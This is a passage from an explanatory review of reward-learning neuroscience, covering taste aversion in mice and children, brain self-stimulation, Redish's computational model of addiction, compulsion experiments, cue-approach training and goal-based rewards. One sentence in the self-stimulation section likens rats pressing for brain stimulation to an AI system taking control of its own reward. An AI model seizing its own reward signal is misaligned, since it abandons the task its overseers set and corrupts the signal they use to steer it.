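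Stimulating the CGRP neurons with light half an hour after the drink was enough to create an aversion in mice that had never been injected with lithium. Again, this worked only for a new flavour. Killing the CGRP neurons impaired learning and abolished the selective reactivation. It is less certain how the amygdala keeps track of the right neurons during the delay. New flavours increased the activity of an enzyme there for longer than they made the neurons fire, and Zimmerman and colleagues suggest this may make those neurons easier to reactivate.

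The innate signal from the CGRP neurons also helps mice learn about tastes during ordinary meals. *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety* reports that taste learning required the neurons' activity, but silencing them while mice drank a nutritious liquid did not change how much the mice drank.

The signal of illness was accurate, but the mice attached it to the harmless grape drink. Blaming a new food is usually sensible, because a food the animal has eaten safely many times is less likely to be the cause. Byrnes calls the mice's mistake a credit assignment failure. In his example, Tessa punches someone who mistakes her for her identical twin, Jessa, and that person is then nervous around Jessa. He adds that the brain can give credit or blame only to things it has a concept of, and a mouse has no concept of lithium chloride.

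People make the same mistake. In 1978, the psychologist Ilene Bernstein studied children with cancer whose drugs caused nausea. SSIB's *Ingestive Classics* recounts that she randomly assigned them either to play with a toy before treatment or to eat an unusual ice cream flavoured with maple and black walnut. The review *The influence of pediatric cancer treatment on taste perception and food hedonics* reports that children who ate the ice cream before nausea-causing drugs were less keen on it two to four weeks later than the comparison children. In another study in the review, 62.5% of children on drugs that upset the gut developed an aversion even to a familiar food, compared with 35.4% of children on other drugs.

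Knowing the real cause may not prevent the aversion. American Scientist's *Taste, Sickness, and Learning* (2015) describes a diner who falls ill after trying a new dish at a familiar restaurant. The diner will probably blame the dish, even while aware that flu or a badly stored ingredient could be responsible, and may feel sick at the thought of it. But other people can use their knowledge of how aversions form. *Incidence and impact of food aversions among patients with cancer* reports that several researchers gave patients a new "scapegoat" food in the hour before chemotherapy, and the patients developed an aversion only to that food. They still associated sickness with a food that had not caused it, but they did not need to eat that food.

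### What can improve a first guess

Many rules fit the same meals, but this is less worrying because animals start out favouring some rules over others. Evolution has supplied some of the starting weights. *Experience-dependent changes in affective valence of taste in male mice* notes that newborn babies suck their lips at a sweet taste and grimace at a bitter one. Genes can also favour some connections over others. *Overshadowing as prevention of anticipatory nausea and vomiting in pediatric cancer patients* cites work by Garcia and Koelling, who found that tastes become linked to nausea more readily than other cues do, so a rat that falls ill is more likely to develop an aversion to what it ate than to the colour of the wall.

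Innate taste circuits respond at the first lick, long before digestion. In rodents, taste signals travel from the tongue to the brainstem and from there to the amygdala and the lateral hypothalamus, according to *Sugars, Sweet Taste Receptors, and Brain Responses*. The rat that avoided the sweet, unfamiliar food would begin to correct its mistake if it got some on its tongue. But these circuits don't help the rat decide whether to try the food. They also respond to sweetness even in a poison such as antifreeze.

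A person can refuse antifreeze because they know what it does to the kidneys. This knowledge is entirely learned, and it leads to a better decision than the innate response to the taste would. It can also distinguish between rules that fit past experience equally well, for instance by explaining why sugar provides energy and familiarity does not. However, its usefulness depends on how well the person understands the causes.

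Imagining a food sometimes engages the innate circuits, but it may not always do so. Before they get any salt, rats short of it seem to predict its specific taste, which their innate circuits can evaluate. We don't know whether the same happens when a person imagines tea jelly, because the 2013 experiment did not examine the hypothalamus or brainstem. If it does, those circuits would be responding to a taste the person has assembled from memories of tea and jelly, so their response could be no more accurate than that prediction.

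Rats and mice also learn about food from one another. *Social learning in humans and other animals* describes experiments by Bennett Galef in which young rats met a rat that had eaten cocoa-flavoured food, and afterwards preferred cocoa to cinnamon. Specialised smell neurons contribute to this learning by responding to chemicals from other rodents, including uroguanylin, which is made in the gut and excreted in urine and faeces. These inborn detectors help give a food value before the animal has eaten any, but the animal still has to learn which food smell came with those chemicals.

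The detector responds to signs that another animal has been eating, not to signs that the food was safe. In *Chemostimuli for guanylyl cyclase-D-expressing olfactory sensory neurons promote the acquisition of preferences* (Kelliher and Munger, 2015), mice sniffed a droplet that smelled of cocoa or cinnamon and contained uroguanylin. They then chose between cocoa and cinnamon foods, both laced with the rat poison warfarin. About 76% of what they ate had the smell from the droplet, compared with 52% for mice whose droplet contained no uroguanylin. The preference was just as strong four days later, when the poison was making many of the mice ill. Other mice were offered a poison-free ginger-flavoured food on the second day, but still took about three quarters of their meal from the poisoned food. Rats also learn to prefer what a sick companion has eaten, so they don't seem to pass on warnings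 this way.

Verbal warnings appear to work mainly by changing learned estimates of value. In *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex*, Atlas, Doll and colleagues (2016) found that instructions changed how the striatum and orbitofrontal cortex, but not the amygdala, learned about unpleasant events. A person who hears that a berry is poisonous can refuse it without tasting one. If the warning was false, their estimate of its value will stay too low until somebody else eats one.

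## Drugs and brain stimulation that mimic reward

Lying to people about a berry can change how much they value it, but an electrode, a laser or a drug can produce the brain's response to reward directly. Heroin does this at an early step, by activating receptors that signal pleasure and normally respond to the body's own opioids. A laser aimed at dopamine neurons acts a step later, adding a false prediction error while the innate response to food stays accurate. Neither heroin nor the laser changes the rule that determines how rewarding a food pellet is given the animal's hunger, so protecting that rule from learning does not prevent these effects.

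### Rats and people that stimulate their own brains

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would press a lever to send a weak electric current into certain parts of their brains. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) recounts that people did the same when they could, and that both people and animals would pass up many other rewards for the stimulation. Such self-stimulation is the nearest animal equivalent of an AI system that takes control of its own reward.

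The people could also say how the stimulation felt, and the most reinforcing kind was not always the most pleasant. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson later found a similar separation in rats. Drugs that act on dopamine changed how readily the rats sought a reward but not their facial expressions when they tasted it, while drugs that act on opioid receptors did change those expressions.

An electric current excites every kind of cell near the electrode. Researchers can now make only the dopamine neurons sensitive to light and stimulate them with a laser. Animals work hard for this stimulation too. Many scientists infer that dopamine signals reward or value, although Saunders (2024) notes that recent studies have begun to question this.

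### False prediction errors

Rats usually learn little about a new cue if another cue already predicts the reward, an effect called blocking. In 2013, Steinberg and colleagues prevented blocking in rats that had learned to expect sugar after one cue. They added a second cue and used a laser to stimulate the rats' dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived. The rats later responded to the second cue as well. Starkweather and Uchida explain that the stimulation created an artificial prediction error when the true error should have been close to 0.

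Suppose the first cue has a value of 1, the second a value of 0, and the sugar is worth r = 1. If the laser adds 0.5 to the error and α = 0.5, both cues gain 0.25, so the rat now expects 1.5 from the pair. If the laser is off on the next trial, the error is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and both cues return to their original values. The overestimate lasts only if the laser keeps firing or the rat doesn't encounter the pair again.

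Starkweather and Uchida cite an experiment in which laser stimulation of dopamine neurons seconds after a cue, without any natural reward, was enough to make the neurons respond to the cue itself.

Silencing the neurons can make the error false in the other direction. Chang and colleagues taught rats that each of two cues came before three pellets. They then presented the cues together with six pellets, which is what the rats should have expected, and silenced the dopamine neurons while the rats ate the last three. The rats later responded less to one of the cues, although they had received all the food it promised. (The researchers had kept presenting the other cue alone with its three pellets, as a reminder of its value.)

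### An error that prediction cannot cancel

A laser that fired on every trial in the sugar example would leave the rat with a stable overestimate. Once the pair of cues is worth 1.5, the true error of −0.5 cancels the laser's 0.5, and learning stops. The neuroscientist David Redish proposed in 2004 that addictive drugs prevent this cancellation. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, changed the prediction error to:

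error = the larger of r + γV(next) − V(now) + D and D

D is the surge of dopamine that the drug causes directly. The drug may also give an ordinary reward, r, which the animal can learn to predict. But the error never falls below D, however much reward the animal expects.

The table compares a cue for food with a cue for a drug. Both rewards are worth r = 1, and nothing of value follows either one. D is 0.5 for the drug, α = 0.5, and γ = 1.

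| Trial | Error with food | Food cue's value afterwards | Error with drug | Drug cue's value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 1.375 |

On trial 3 with the drug, the first expression gives 1 + 0 − 1.125 + 0.5 = 0.375. This is less than D, so the error is D, which is 0.5. From then on, every dose adds 0.25 to the cue's value, which reaches 3.125 after ten doses and keeps growing. In Redish's simulations, D was only 0.025 for a reward of 1, so the drug started out much like any other reward and slowly overtook the others.

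The model predicts that experienced users will care less about price. In the example, a cost of 1 cancels 73% of the drug cue's value after three doses but only 32% after ten. Users can still choose an alternative reward if it is large enough, which fits evidence that people choose cocaine less often when offered more money instead.

The model also predicts two surges of dopamine in an experienced animal, one at the cue and another at the drug. Researchers have since observed the first in the core of the nucleus accumbens and the second in its shell, whereas the model has a single dopamine signal.

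### Tests with cocaine and nicotine

The prediction about blocking is easier to test. If a drug always produces a positive prediction error, an animal should learn about a new cue even when another cue already predicts the drug. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this with cocaine in 2007 and found that rats showed ordinary blocking, meaning they learned little about the new cue.

*Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected* (Marks, Kearns and colleagues, 2010) tested another consequence of the formula. Rats learned to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine. The researchers then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. Suppose the remaining lever has a value of 3.125, and the smaller dose has r = 0.5 and D = 0.25. An ordinary learning rule would give a negative error, but Redish's formula gives an error of +0.25, so the lever should become more attractive.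 The results did not fit this prediction.

Cocaine may be a poor test, however. It slows the removal of dopamine after neurons release it, but it tends to inhibit the neurons' firing, so it may not imitate the brief burst of firing that signals a prediction error. Nicotine does increase such bursts, so Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) compared it with food in 134 rats (*The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*). The rats first had ten daily sessions with one cue, then four with a second cue added. Finally, they could press a lever to produce the second cue.

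With food, rats made 69% of their presses on the lever that produced the second cue if that cue had been the only reliable predictor, and 59% if the first cue had already predicted the food, which is ordinary blocking. With nicotine, the figures were 55% and 57%. But neither nicotine group pressed for the second cue reliably more often than chance, so the rats may have learned too little about it for blocking to show.

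The researchers then looked at the seven nicotine rats that had pressed most for the first cue. These rats averaged 91% for the first cue and 74% for the second, a drop that was not statistically significant. The scores of eight similar food rats fell significantly, from 92% to 66%. Redish regards this as exactly what his model predicted for the minority of animals that overvalue the drug. His reading is generous, because the nicotine rats' scores also fell, and seven rats are too few to conclude that blocking was absent.

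Many rats prefer a sweet drink to cocaine, which is also a problem for the idea that a drug's value keeps growing. In tests where each reward requires more presses than the last, rats work harder for cocaine than for saccharin, yet the same rats usually pick saccharin when offered both. Redish suggests that the two tests engage different decision systems. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (2010) supports the simpler explanation that cocaine, a stimulant, makes rats press more as it builds up in the body. When 23 rats had to wait ten minutes after each dose, they worked no harder for cocaine than for sweetened water.

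A minority of rats choose cocaine over saccharin, and Redish reports that these rats will also cross an electrified floor to get the drug. His model may therefore describe some animals better than others. However, nobody had shown that the rats that chose cocaine were also the ones that failed to show blocking.

### Later versions of the model

Redish doubted from the start that any value in the brain could grow forever. In another version of his simulation, he reduced the effect of dopamine by 1% after each dose, so the hundredth dose had about 37% of the first one's effect. Values then stayed finite, but the simulated users behaved similarly.

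In a later model by Dezfouli and colleagues (2009), long-term drug use shifts the baseline against which the brain judges rewards. In a model by Piray and colleagues (2010), drugs disrupt the valuation used in planning and speed up habit learning. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* (2013) tries to explain why people with an addiction may seek a drug intensely while rating its value as low. In this model, the drug's false error builds up mostly at the lower, habitual levels of a decision hierarchy, so the higher levels can still judge the drug accurately.

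Habits cannot fully explain addiction because, as Redish points out, someone who robs a shop to pay for drugs is not carrying out a well-practised routine. In 2008, he and colleagues argued that addiction is a symptom with many possible causes, including false errors, fast habit formation, mistaken beliefs and a strong preference for immediate rewards. This account is more plausible than one with a single cause, but it is harder to refute because evidence against one cause does not rule out the others.

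### Mice that accept shocks for dopamine

Drugs have many effects besides raising dopamine, so Christian Lüscher's laboratory at the University of Geneva tested the effect of dopamine alone. In an experiment published in 2015, mice could press a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons with a laser, and all of them learned to do so. When the stimulation came with a mild electric shock to the feet, some mice stopped pressing and others continued. Those that continued had more activity in the orbitofrontal cortex.

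The laboratory repeated the experiment with 109 mice, and more than half persevered. Pascoli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction*, found that the connection from the orbitofrontal cortex to the dorsal (upper) striatum was stronger in these mice. The number of neurons that responded to the laser did not explain the difference. Before the shocks began, both groups had stimulated themselves equally often, and they worked equally hard when each stimulation required more presses. So when the stimulation was safe, the mice that persevered did not seem to value it more than the others did.

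The researchers then changed the connection directly. One minute of rapid stimulation strengthened it in mice that had stopped pressing because of the shocks, and these mice began to press compulsively. In persevering mice, five minutes of slow stimulation combined with a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor weakened the connection, and the compulsion declined. Slow stimulation alone did not weaken it. Another treatment corrected a change in how the cells released their chemical signal but did not change the connection's strength or the mice's perseverance.

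Over two months, 26 mice went through three rounds of punishment with shocks, and those that persevered in the first round generally persevered in the last (correlation 0.88). Briefly silencing the orbitofrontal cortex was more effective than this experience, temporarily reducing the mice's stimulation under punishment from 73% to 46% of its usual rate.

Cocaine can produce a similar pattern. In *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum* (Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues, 2022), mice gave themselves cocaine, and again only a fraction kept taking it when they risked a shock. These mice had stronger connections onto both main types of output neuron in the dorsal striatum. The connections onto one type were already strong after the cocaine training, while those onto the other strengthened during the sessions with shocks.

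It is unclear whether the stronger connection stores a habit, a high value for the stimulation or a low weight for the shock. Lüscher, Robbins and Everitt, in *The transition to compulsion in addiction* (2020), contrast the Geneva results, in which the cortex has too much influence, with evidence from drug users and other animal studies that habits take over as the prefrontal cortex loses control. They suggest that the findings disagree partly because some experiments study how animals seek a drug and others study how they take it.

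The circuit also extends beyond the cortex and striatum. In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* (2026), mice poked their noses into a hole for laser stimulation, and every third stimulation came with a shock. Some mice again stopped while others persevered, although both groups had worked equally hard for the laser. The study found that the superior colliculus, a brainstem structure that helps mice flee from shapes overhead, influences this compulsion. An innate circuit may therefore affect how strongly a mouse persists despite punishment, even when a laser supplies the reward.

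### When the false signal stops

A false training signal ends when the laser is turned off or the drug leaves the body, but what the animal learned from it may last much longer. In the 2015 experiment, the Geneva mice still relapsed in response to cues after weeks without stimulation.

Redish's model does not explain this persistence well. Without the drug, the model uses the ordinary prediction error, which can be negative. If a cue with a value of 3.125 appears and nothing follows, the error is 0 + 0 − 3.125 = −3.125, and with α = 0.5 the cue's value falls to 1.56 after one encounter and 0.78 after two. Redish noted that real dopamine neurons can't signal negative errors this strongly, because their baseline firing rate is low and can't drop below zero. If negative errors had a tenth of the effect, halving the cue's value would take about 14 encounters instead of one. A person who avoids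 the cue would have no such encounters, so its value would not fall.

Even a long run of disappointments may leave the old value intact if the brain treats them as a new situation. In a model that Redish and colleagues published in 2007, wins raise the value of the current situation, whereas losses can make the learner decide that it is in a different one. A gambler whose machine stops paying may conclude that the machine is "cold" and keep a high value for playing it when it is "hot". This can happen without a drug, and even when every payout is accurate, because the error is in which situation the gambler assigns the losses to.

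Animals can also keep seeking a drug after it has made them ill. *Evidence for Habitual and Goal-Directed Behavior Following Devaluation of Cocaine* (2009) describes rats that gave themselves cocaine for nearly six hours a day by the third week of training. The researchers then paired cocaine with illness in one group. After 30 days without the drug, these rats responded to the place where they used to get it as much as rats whose illness had been unrelated to cocaine. The study also found goal-directed behaviour, so the rats still had some sensitivity to cocaine's link with illness.

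### Cues that attract more than they should

Robinson and Berridge's theory of *incentive sensitization* holds that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system overreactive, so that a cue attracts a person more strongly than its learned value warrants, even if that value is correct. The person may want the drug intensely without enjoying it or expecting to enjoy it, even long after withdrawal has ended.

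Zhang and colleagues describe this with κ, the same factor they used for salt. Suppose a cue predicts a reward with a learned value of 1, and nothing of value follows. If sensitization raises κ from 1 to 3, the cue attracts the animal as though it were worth 3. In Redish's model, the brain would have to learn a value of 3 through repeated false errors. The theories therefore make different predictions for a cue that an animal learned about before it had the drug. Sensitization can make that cue more attractive at once, while a false error can change its value only when the animal meets it again.

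The two processes can also occur together. *Nicotine enhances the ability of cues to control behavior* (2025) reports that nicotine made cues influence behaviour more strongly and trigger more dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum. Stronger attraction could lead an animal to take more of a drug, and each dose could then further train the animal's values.

Drugs for Parkinson's disease replace or imitate dopamine, and some patients who take them develop compulsive gambling or shopping. *Parkinson's disease under dopamine replacement therapy as a human framework* (2026) proposes using such treatment to study the mechanisms of addiction in humans. Patients take the drugs to help them move, so their compulsions need not begin with a search for pleasure. However, either false prediction errors or stronger attraction could produce these compulsions.

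If incentive sensitization is right, correcting a learned value will not always correct behaviour. The reward signal and the value can both be accurate while the cue's pull is too strong. The prediction error is then 0, so it triggers no correction. The same step that lets a salt-starved rat approach a cue it had learned to avoid also lets drugs distort behaviour without changing what the animal has learned.

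Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Choice and Compulsion*, argue that this pull does not make drug use wholly involuntary. They compare the dopamine system to perception. People can do little to change how either works, but they can still influence what they do in response.

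## Choices, attention and self-set goals that change human preferences

Drugs and lasers change learned values by acting on the brain from outside. People's preferences can also shift without a drug or any outside reward, for instance after they press a button while looking at a picture of a snack. People even pursue goals that no innate circuit could detect, such as finishing a crossword.

### Pressing a button for a snack

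In *cue-approach training*, which Tom Schonberg and colleagues introduced in 2014, hungry volunteers first bid money for snacks, which shows how much they want each one. They then see pictures of the snacks for one second each. For some snacks, always the same ones, a tone sounds about three quarters of a second after the picture appears, and the volunteers must press a button before the picture vanishes. Nobody wins or eats anything at this stage. Finally, the volunteers choose one snack from each of a series of pairs, knowing they will get one of their choices. They originally valued the two snacks in each pair about equally, but only one came with the tone. If the training had no effect, they would pick that snack half the time.

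*The Cue-Approach Task as a General Mechanism for Long-Term Non-Reinforced Behavioral Change* (Salomon, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, 2018) reports ten such experiments with 255 people, using faces, abstract patterns and emotional scenes as well as snacks. The table gives the results of the six experiments with the most repetitions. Each had a single training session of about 40 minutes.

| Pictures | Cue | Trained item chosen, liked items | Trained item chosen, less liked items | Liked items at follow-up |
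|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snacks | Visual pattern | 61.7% | 55.6% (not significant) | 56.9% after two months |
| Snacks | Unpleasant sound | 58.4% | 61.2% | 59.4% after two months |
| Faces | Tone | 69.8% | 68.5% | 66.8% after one month |
| Abstract patterns | Tone | 62.0% | 66.9% | 60.8% after six months |
| Pleasant scenes | Visual pattern | 61.5% | 66.7% | Not tested |
| Unpleasant scenes | Visual pattern | 55.8% (not significant) | 53.3% (not significant) | Not tested |

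The effect is modest but has appeared in many samples. It was absent for liked faces in an earlier experiment with fewer repetitions and older photographs, where people chose the trained face only 52.4% of the time.

The unpleasant sound is the most informative case because it made the snacks more attractive. People rated the sound 7.5 out of 10 for unpleasantness, so simple conditioning should have had the opposite effect. Salomon and colleagues also review earlier work showing that the effect requires both a cue and time pressure. Pressing a button without a cue had no effect, and neither did a cue that left a full second to respond. The preference appeared even when people chose with their eyes, so it was more than a learned hand movement. The usual explanation is that the cue draws attention to the snack at a critical moment, and this attention raises the snack's value.

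Another possibility is that pressing in time feels like a small success, which the brain rewards. *Mechanisms of Choice Behavior Shift Using Cue-approach Training* listed this kind of internal reinforcement as one of several possible explanations. Itzkovitch, Oren and colleagues (2025) favour it in *Mechanisms of Long-Term Nonexternally Reinforced Preference Change*. They trained 56 people with a neutral cue and 51 with a cue that showed a sum of money they might win. Straight after training, the odds of choosing the trained snack over the other were 1.25 to 1 in the neutral group and 1.20 to 1 in the money group. A month later they were 1.24 and 0.97, so the money group no longer preferred the trained snack. After about a year they were 1.35 and 1.01, but only 15 and 18 people were left. The difference between the groups was statistically significant only at one month.

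If attention raised the value directly, the change is drift in the strict sense, because no reward accounts for it. If the brain rewarded itself for pressing in time, it wrongly credited that reward to the snack, much as mice blamed a grape drink for an illness it had not caused. Nobody recorded from the innate circuits during training, but the snacks were unchanged, so a hungry person's innate response to eating them presumably did not change either.

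It is also unclear whether eating the snacks would correct the preference. They were popular brands that people may well have eaten between sessions, but the researchers did not report whether they did. Eating could not correct a preference for an abstract pattern.

Salomon and colleagues used the same pairs at follow-up as on the first day. People who had chosen the trained item both times on the first day chose it again in 75% to 82% of cases, depending on the experiment. Those who had never chosen it on the first day chose it at follow-up in 24% to 35% of cases. Psychologists have long debated whether such consistency reflects stable tastes that the first measurement missed or whether choosing an item makes people like it more.

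### Choices that seem to change preferences

In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household products, let them choose one of two as a gift, and then asked them to rate the products again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen product and fall for the rejected one. The usual explanation was *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of having given up something good, which people reduce by deciding it wasn't so good. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, note that experiments of this design repeatedly produced the same pattern over 50 years.

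Chen and Risen showed in 2010 that the pattern can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a person's true liking is 6 for a toaster and 4 for a lamp, but ratings are imprecise and both happen to get a 5. The person chooses the toaster because they like it more. When they rate the products again, the most likely ratings are 6 and 4. The toaster's rating would then have risen by 1 and the lamp's fallen by 1, even though the choice didn't change how much the person likes either.

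*Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* describes a test of whether choosing between items changes how people rate them. Some participants rated the items, chose, and rated them again. Others gave both ratings before they chose, so the choice could not have influenced either. The ratings of chosen and rejected items moved apart by about as much in both groups. Three years after this test, Izuma and Murayama complained that researchers were still publishing studies that used the old rate-choose-rate design and ignored the problem.

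The effect has survived better controls, however. *When Flexibility Is Stable* reviews two replies. Sagarin and Skowronski showed mathematically that the problem shrinks as choices become more random, since a random choice reveals nothing about true liking. Sharot and colleagues used "blind" choices, in which people believed they were choosing but were not. Such a choice can't reveal a hidden preference, yet people's ratings still shifted afterwards. So choosing probably changes preferences, though by less than the older studies suggested. It is less clear whether people must remember the choice for their preferences to change. *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* links the change to memory, while *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes lasting changes in liking for smells as implicit.

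Chen and Risen's objection does not apply to the average effect of cue-approach training, because there the researchers decided which items got the cue.

Later experience can correct only part of the change in value that choosing causes. Suppose two snacks are each worth 0.5, and choosing one raises its value to 0.6 and lowers the other's to 0.4. Eating the chosen snack gives a reward of 0.5, so with a learning rate of α = 0.5 its value falls to 0.55. The rejected snack stays at 0.4 until the person eats it, like the rejected paintings whose outcomes people never learned. If each further choice of the chosen snack also adds 0.1 to its value, its value after each meal settles at 0.6, and accurate rewards never bring it back to 0.5.

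### Images that stand for success

In these experiments, people acquired preferences without trying to. People can also decide what counts as success. McDougle and colleagues reported in 2022 that when people treat an abstract image as a goal, it can train behaviour much as a reward does. Participants used feedback to learn which options to choose. The feedback was either points or one of two unfamiliar images, and a label before each choice showed which image was the goal. The images changed from trial to trial, so participants had no time to learn a stored value for any of them.

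People learned from the images, though less well than from points. Brain scans showed reward-like signals in the circuits that dopamine neurons supply. Activity in prefrontal areas seemed to shape these signals. These areas are involved in executive function, the ability to hold information in mind and use it for the task at hand. This may be a human counterpart of the inferred values that appear to reach dopamine neurons in rats.

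In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) examined why goals are harder to learn from than points. Participants had to learn which of three keys was correct for each of six pictures, with 12 attempts per picture. In some blocks a correct key earned a point, and in others it produced the goal image. Among 54 students, accuracy was lower with goal images than with points, even when the goal image stayed the same throughout the block (the 95% confidence interval for the gap was 3 to 10 percentage points). Accuracy fell further as the number of different goal images rose from one to four.

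The students also had to press a separate key whenever a good outcome appeared, and they did this as accurately for goal images as for points, so they had not simply forgotten which image was the goal. Molinaro and Collins conclude that keeping a goal in mind uses working memory that learning also needs.

A second experiment, with 51 students, used eight simple shapes as outcomes. In some blocks, a single feature identified every goal; for instance, all the goal shapes were filled in. In others, students had to combine colour, shape and filling to identify the goals. Both kinds of block had the same number of goals, but accuracy was 3 to 13 percentage points higher with the simple rule. Molinaro and Collins propose that people compress their goals into a rule, which moves into long-term memory and then takes little effort to apply.

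In another of their experiments, the goal images never changed. Learning from them started out worse than learning from ordinary rewards but eventually became about as efficient. The students also came to prefer the goal images to the others, despite having no preference at first, so they had apparently stored the value that the instructions gave those images.

A compressed rule can misgeneralize. A student who has learned "filled shapes are good" will value a new filled shape that was never a goal. Molinaro and Collins suggest testing for such errors but have not yet done so. They also mention the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of *value capture*, in which people come to pursue a simple measure at the expense of the richer value it was meant to represent. For example, someone might take up running for their health and end up caring mostly about their weekly distance.

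### Goals that change what a reward is worth

A goal can also distort what people learn from ordinary rewards. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* proposes that people learn from a mixture of the actual payoff and an internal reward for meeting their goal, such as picking the better of two options. In simple form:

reward used for learning = ω × success + (1 − ω) × payoff

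Success is scored 1 or 0, and ω (omega) sets how much it counts relative to the reward. Suppose ω is 0.5. Option A gives a reward of 0.2 but is always paired with something worse, so choosing it counts as a success and its value is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. Option B gives a reward of 0.8 but is always paired with something better, so choosing it doesn't count as a success and its value is 0 + 0.4 = 0.4. A person who later has to choose between A and B will prefer A, even though its reward is a quarter of B's and every reward signal was accurate.

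Attention affects the size of this distortion. In an experiment by Hayes and Wedell, people who occasionally had to estimate how much each option paid were less prone to it than people who had to say how they felt about the options. Experience can also reduce the distortion if it includes choices between options from different pairs.

Some brain activity that researchers had attributed to reward may reflect goals instead. When people choose the best item from a set, the most rewarding item is also the one that fits the goal. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019) separated the two by sometimes asking people to choose the worst item (*Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*). Fit with the goal explained both choices and brain activity better than reward did. They also found separate signals of expected reward, so the goal had not replaced the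 brain's ordinary valuation.

### Learned settings for learning

A person can also learn how to learn. In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues proposed that dopamine slowly adjusts the connections of the prefrontal cortex over many tasks until the network can learn new tasks through its activity, without further changes to its connections. *Advanced Reinforcement Learning and Its Connections with Brain Neuroscience* describes this process, called *meta-reinforcement learning*, as one learning algorithm giving rise to a second, more efficient one.

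Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, found evidence for something similar in mice. The mice chose between two options whose chances of reward switched from time to time, and over many sessions they became better at adjusting. When the researchers blocked changes in the strength of connections in the orbitofrontal cortex, the mice did not improve like this. Mice that were already experts could still adjust from trial to trial under the same treatment. The slow learning across sessions therefore seems to need changes in these connections, while the fast learning from trial to trial can run on neural activity.

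An animal's past learning can therefore determine how strongly a later reward corrects its values. Suppose two people each start with an error of 1 in a learned value. One has lived where rewards rarely change and has settled on a learning rate of 0.1, while the other is used to frequent change and has settled on 0.5. After five accurate rewards, 59% of the error remains in the first person and 3% in the second.

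*Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes such settings as expectations about what kind of task will come next. These expectations speed up learning when a new task resembles earlier ones and cause mistakes when it doesn't. As an example of relying on them too much, the paper describes a student who uses Italian words as a guide to Spanish and gets "dog" wrong, because it is *cane* in Italian but *perro* in Spanish.

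The settings may even control what a person thinks about before choosing. When monkeys decided between two pictures, activity in their orbitofrontal cortex alternated between representing the value of one picture and the value of the other. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* reports the same alternation in an artificial network that had learned, through meta-reinforcement learning, which option to consider next. Learning could therefore produce this pattern, though the resemblance doesn't show that it does so in monkeys.

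### The dispute over where goals come from

Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?* (2019), start from what they call the reward paradox. A video game awards points, but nothing in nature does, so the brain has to work out how good an event is. They accept that the hypothalamus does this for hunger and similar needs, but argue that people also learn new targets, or *setpoints*, for things such as financial stability, professional status and moral worth, and that value is progress towards them. As in the model of the reward from salt, the reward is the reduction in distance to the target, but these setpoints are learned, whereas the body's ideal sodium level is innate. The same achievement can therefore bring different rewards, depending on a target the person has learned or chosen. Suppose a runner whose longest run is 6 kilometres manages 8. If the target was 10, the distance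 to it falls from 4 to 2, so the reward is 2. If the target was 7, the runner goes from 1 kilometre short of it to 1 kilometre past it, so the reward is 0. (A more realistic model would not penalise the runner for overshooting.)

They think this describes big decisions better than standard reward learning does. A student choosing a career, for example, can't compare the rewards of every possible future. She decides to become a lawyer and then studies for her exams because that brings her closer to law school.

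As evidence, Juechems and Summerfield cite a brain-imaging study by Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues, *A Network for Computing Value Equilibrium in the Human Medial Prefrontal Cortex*. Participants stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants, and their earnings depended on whichever animal they had fewer of. Their choices reflected both the current offer and the imbalance in the zoo. One part of the medial prefrontal cortex tracked how far a choice reduced the imbalance, and a neighbouring region tracked the imbalance itself. But the researchers had set the goal and paid participants for meeting it, as Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge. The study therefore shows how the brain might track a target, but not that a target is rewarding without the money.

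Byrnes holds that every human motivation traces back to innate drives. In *Two subsystems*, he distinguishes these drives from explicit goals such as getting out of debt, which arise from a complicated interaction between the drives and what a person has learned. For example, a person can learn that debt leads to worry or disapproval, and the innate response to those experiences makes escaping debt attractive. On this view, a setpoint for wealth is also a learned value.

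Byrnes can explain why so many people want money or status and so few want to own as many pebbles as possible, which the idea of setpoints does not explain. But his view is hard to refute. The innate drives he proposes include curiosity and a range of social instincts, and nobody has a complete list, so a defender can nearly always find a drive that might account for a given goal.

Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, accept that some goals get their value from innate needs, as when someone trains as a doctor for the salary and the comforts it will buy. But they doubt that evolution could have supplied a separate reward for every pastime people enjoy, such as Sudoku. People also copy goals from one another. Molinaro and Collins admit that their account is somewhat circular, because goals determine what is rewarding and rewards help determine which goals people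 adopt. They suggest that this circularity may help explain habits and addiction.

*Subjective functions* (2025) proposes that a fixed rule generates a person's goals. Under this rule, people favour goals from which they expect a large positive prediction error, or positive surprise. A runner who can easily manage 10 kilometres gets no surprise from doing it again, so the rule favours a new target. This fits people's tendency to get used to success and to prefer rewards that increase. But the proposal is not yet a practical algorithm, and its quantitative predictions about how people select goals still need testing.

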